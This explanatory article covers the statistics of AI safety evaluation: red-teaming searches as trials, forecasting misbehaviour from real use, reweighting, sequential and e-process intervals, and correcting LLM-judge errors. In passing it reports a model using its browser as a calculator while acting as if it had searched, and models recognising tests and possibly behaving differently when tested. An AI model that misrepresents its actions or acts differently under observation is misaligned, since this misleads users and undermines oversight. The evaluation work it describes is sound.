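In red teaming, people or programs look for prompts that make a model fail. Each failure proves that the model can fail, but the number found depends on how long and how well they searched, so it is not a rate.

A search that finds nothing is also easy to misread. An expert may send a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the prompts are not independent. If ten experts each run such a search from scratch and all fail, the result is 0 successes in 10 trials, and the exact 95% upper bound on the chance that another such search succeeds is 26%. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent would give a bound of 0.3%, but on a different and much less useful quantity.

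The value of a failed search also depends on how well the method separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed search is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed search is only 1.5 times as likely, and five failures in a row provide less evidence than one failure of the better method. An evaluator can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by trying the method on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish this rate.

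### Use that changes after the test

A random sample of real requests avoids these selection problems, but it describes use at the time of sampling. Williams and colleagues tested how well such a sample predicts later use. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A model grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the model's measured rates in use.

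The forecasts were informative but far from exact. For 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, they had smaller errors than forecasts based on the hard prompts. But assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same worked about as well overall, because many rates had barely changed.

The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. An interval formula accounts only for sampling error, which is rarely that large. For example, the exact interval for 2 cases in 100,000 has an upper limit of about 7.

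Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools worked. Without those differences, changes in the conversations themselves would have caused errors of a factor of at most about 2.5. This result is encouraging for neighbouring releases of one product, but Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show what happens when a model gains major new abilities.

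Outside researchers rarely have access to recent traffic. Using public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were still correct about 64% of the time with these chats.

Models are also less likely to recognise realistic conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger test of the same kind will give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested, but not of how it behaves in real use.

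### Narrower claims and reweighting

The simplest reply to the sceptic is to claim less. "The model complied with none of these 50 English prompts" is true whatever users send later. An evaluator who wants to say more about use can divide requests into categories, estimate the rate in each, and weight the rates by each category's share of use:

overall rate = Σ share × rate

SE² = Σ share² × p(1 − p)/n

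Here, p is the observed rate in a category and n is its number of prompts. Suppose a test contains many disguised requests because they are the hardest to refuse:

| Category | Prompts | Compliances | Observed rate | Share of harmful requests in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 50 | 1 | 2% | 80% |
| Role play | 50 | 5 | 10% | 15% |
| Disguised requests | 100 | 40 | 40% | 5% |

The model complied with 46 of 200 prompts, or 23%. The reweighted rate is 1.6% + 1.5% + 2.0% = 5.1%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The normal-approximation interval is 1.7% to 8.5%, but it relies on a single compliance in the largest category. Uniform priors give a more cautious answer:

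```python
import numpy as np

hits = np.array([1, 5, 40])
n = np.array([50, 50, 100])
share = np.array([0.80, 0.15, 0.05])

rng = np.random.default_rng()
rates = rng.beta(1 + hits, 1 + n - hits, size=(100_000, 3))
print(np.percentile(rates @ share, [2.5, 97.5]))   # about 0.04 and 0.12
```

This interval is somewhat high because each category adds its own imaginary compliance, which is the averaging problem described earlier. Reweighting also reduces precision. Half the prompts are in a category with 5% of the weight, so the 200 prompts estimate the rate about as precisely as 75 evenly weighted ones would.

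Each category's share of harmful use can affect the overall rate as much as the test results do. If disguised requests rise to 20% of harmful use and direct requests fall to 65%, the overall rate becomes 10.8%, even though the model hasn't changed. If evaluators publish the rate for each category, readers can redo this calculation when use changes.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies the same idea to coding prompts without fixed categories. Its method estimates how common each kind of prompt is in an old benchmark and in a new one, then gives more weight to old results whose prompts are more typical of the new benchmark. Neither version can correct for kinds of request that are missing from the test. Both also assume that the tested prompts are representative of similar prompts, so the sceptic's objection applies again within each kind of prompt.

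Choosing hard items on purpose does no harm if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection, because weighting the results can correct for the selection. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million, but a sample chosen to include more risky conversations could contain several.

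### Use that no test covers

Sometimes the evaluator knows that the test leaves out part of real use but knows nothing about the model's behaviour there. The safest assumption is that the model always fails in the untested part. If that part makes up a share u of use, and B is the upper bound for the rest, then

overall rate ≤ (1 − u) × B + u

Suppose 50 clean prompts represent 90% of harmful use and give a uniform-prior bound of 5.7% for that 90%. The overall rate could still be as high as 0.9 × 5.7% + 10%, or about 15%, because the prompts don't cover the other 10% of use. More prompts of the same kind could never bring this bound below 10%. If the 50 clean prompts were instead drawn at random from all harmful use, the 5.7% bound would apply to all of it.

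An evaluator with some evidence about the untested part can use a lower figure. If the evaluator is sure that the model complies with at most 30% of those requests, the bound falls to 8.1%. But if the test represents no known part of use, u and the bound are both 100%, which is Kaur's result.

### Testing until a result appears

The intervals so far also assume that the number of items didn't depend on the results. Suppose one evaluator plans 50 prompts and sees one compliance, on the last prompt. Another keeps testing until the first compliance, which also comes on prompt 50. The probability of the observed sequence is θ(1 − θ)^49 for both, so the uniform prior gives them the same posterior, Beta(2, 50), and the same interval, 0.5% to 10.4%.

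The exact intervals differ because they depend on which other results were possible. The upper limit is 10.6% for the evaluator who planned 50 prompts and 7.3% for the one who stopped at the first compliance. The second limit is lower because the only results that would suggest a lower rate are those in which the first compliance takes more prompts to appear.

Although the posterior is the same, its coverage at a particular rate can change a lot. Suppose the true rate is 1% and evaluators always stop at the first compliance. If the first compliance comes within 23 prompts, the uniform-prior interval starts above 1%. This happens in 21% of tests, so coverage is only 79%. Coverage is about the same at other low rates, but over 99% at a true rate of 50%. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, it is still exactly 95%, because the proof of average coverage holds for any stopping rule that depends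 only on the results.

Extending a test after a disappointing result causes a similar problem for exact bounds. Suppose a developer wants a one-sided upper bound of 5.8%, which requires 0 compliances in 50 prompts. If there is one compliance, the developer extends the test to 80 prompts, where a single compliance would give about the same bound. If there is a second, the developer extends it to 107. When the true rate is just above 5.8%, this procedure wrongly supports the claim that it is lower in about 9% of tests instead of 5%. More extensions would raise the error rate further.

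### Intervals that allow constant checking

Some intervals remain valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. One way to build them uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed rate v. If v is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval consists of all the rates against which the gambler still has less than $20. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth an e-process.

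The uniform prior provides one way to bet. After s successes in n trials, the wealth is the probability of the observed sequence under the uniform prior, divided by its probability at v:

wealth = [s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!] / [v^s × (1 − v)^(n − s)]

After 50 clean prompts, this is 1/[51 × (1 − v)^50], which reaches 20 at v = 12.9%. Here are the resulting intervals for two familiar results:

| Result | Uniform-prior interval | Interval valid at every look |
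|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0.05% to 7.0% | 0% to 12.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 10.9% to 61.0% | 3.7% to 73.3% |

The interval is wider because it keeps at least 95% coverage at every true rate, no matter when or why testing stops.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to reduce the number of items that need expensive grading. The evaluator starts with a large pool of items and a cheap prediction of the model's score on each. The method is more likely to select items where the prediction seems least reliable, but every remaining item has some chance of selection. After each item is graded, the method corrects the predicted average using the prediction's error on that item, divided by the item's chance of selection. Testing stops when the interval is narrow enough.

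In simulated tests that stopped when the interval was five points wide, the *CELEUS* interval missed the true value 2.1% of the time. Cer-Eval, an earlier method also designed for 95% coverage, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the items and to calculate the interval, and its coverage guarantee doesn't account for this reuse.

On three real benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed between 3,156 and 5,840 graded items to reach that width, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard e-process. But an evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most about 1,540 random items for an ordinary interval of the same width, so the savings matter mainly to people who need to monitor results as they arrive.

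The method is also a poor fit for small test sets. For a claim about new items, the pool must consist of independent draws from the population, and the interval needs an extra margin that depends on the pool's size. This margin is about 0.6 points for the smallest of the three benchmarks, which has 68,221 items, but it would be 21 points on each side for a pool of 50 prompts.

### Graders that make mistakes

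So far, we have assumed that the grader is always right. Many evaluators use a language model as the grader, called a judge, and judges make mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it does.

If the true rate of harmful replies is θ, the judge flags some of them correctly and some harmless replies by mistake:

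flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false alarm rate flags 4 of 100 replies, the corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 1.1%. At that rate, about three of the four flags would be false alarms.

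The same correction applies to the interval. Wilson's interval for 4 of 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%. Applying the formula to both limits and raising the negative lower limit to zero gives 0% to 7.9%. The interval should include zero because, even if all 100 replies were harmless, the judge would flag four or more in 35% of tests.

This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly, but in practice the evaluator estimates them by comparing the judge's grades with human ones on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. Its formula adds one success and one failure to each calibration count. If the 3% came from 100 harmless replies and the 90% from 20 harmful ones, the interval for 4 flags in 100 becomes 0% to 9.0%. Grading many more replies with the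 same judge could reduce the upper limit only to about 4.4%, because the false alarm rate would remain uncertain. When harmful replies are rare, most of the human effort should therefore go into checking harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors had almost no coverage at most true rates, while coverage for the corrected intervals stayed close to 95%. The uncorrected intervals missed the true rate because they were centered on the wrong value and the large number of test items made them narrow.

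The correction works poorly for a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity is close to its false alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in an AI agent's conversations. It argues that when a judge flags nothing, the true rate can't be bounded without human grades. That is right if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is known to be 20%, no flags in 50 replies gives an upper bound of 5.8%/0.2, or 29%.

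The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the calibration and test items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs of items were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study computed its intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and varying the two error rates, so they include both sources of uncertainty.

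### Combining human and model grades

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Humans grade a random sample of the test items, and the evaluator adds the average difference between human and judge to the judge's overall result:

estimate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 4% of 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge flags five and humans find two harmful. The estimated rate of harmful replies is 4% + (2% − 5%), or 1%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's grades less weight when they predict human grades poorly.

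The human-graded items have to be a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that the method is biased when the true rate differs between these items and the rest. For example, if half the replies in the calibration set are harmful, the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false alarm rate flags 46.5% of the set, so the correction is +3.5 points. Adding this to a flagged rate of 4% gives 7.5%, although the true rate is 1.1%. The Rogan–Gladen formula is correct here as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

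Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades the combined data are worth. With H human grades among N items, and a correlation ρ between human and judge grades, the number is

H / [1 − ρ²(1 − H/N)]

A judge that seems accurate may add little to a test of rare misuse. For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.22 when 1.1% of replies are harmful. Combining its grades for 1,000 replies with human grades for 100 of them would then give about the same precision as 125 human grades alone. If half the replies were harmful, ρ² would be 0.76 and the equivalent would be about 317 human grades. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

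### High agreement does not make a judge safe to use

Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with humans and, if agreement is high, analyse its scores as if humans had given them. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equal conditions, using judges with various biases. A valid test should find a false difference 5% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, false differences were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called almost perfect. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

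This is probably because high agreement means little random error, which makes a small systematic bias easier to mistake for a real difference. For pass-or-fail grades, the false positive rate fell as agreement rose, but it was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). These figures depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate. Unbiased judges produced false findings at the normal rate.

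A judge can create a false difference between models if its error rates differ from one model to another. Suppose two models both give harmful replies to 10% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 3% of the first model's harmless replies and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer refusals. Overall agreement is good, with a kappa of about 0.72, but the judge flags 11.7% of the first model's replies and 16.2% of the second's. An ordinary test would find a false difference about 15% of the time with 100 separate prompts per model, and about 83% of the time with 1,000.

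Bias can also hide a real improvement. In Arawjo's example with synthetic data, a change to a system prompt made feedback shorter and better, but the judge gave longer replies higher scores. The judge's raw scores showed no difference between the versions, even though its agreement with humans was 0.83. With 15 human-graded items per version, prediction-powered inference estimated an improvement of 1.43 points on a 25-point scale, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The simulated improvement was 1.5 points.

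Arawjo advises correcting the judge's scores however closely they agree with human grades. He recommends using at least 30 randomly chosen human grades per condition, on items that weren't used to tune the judge. Even perfect agreement on 30 items is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 9.5%, but the standard correction would treat the judge as flawless. When agreement is perfect, he suggests adding two imaginary items to the human-graded sample, one false alarm and one missed failure.
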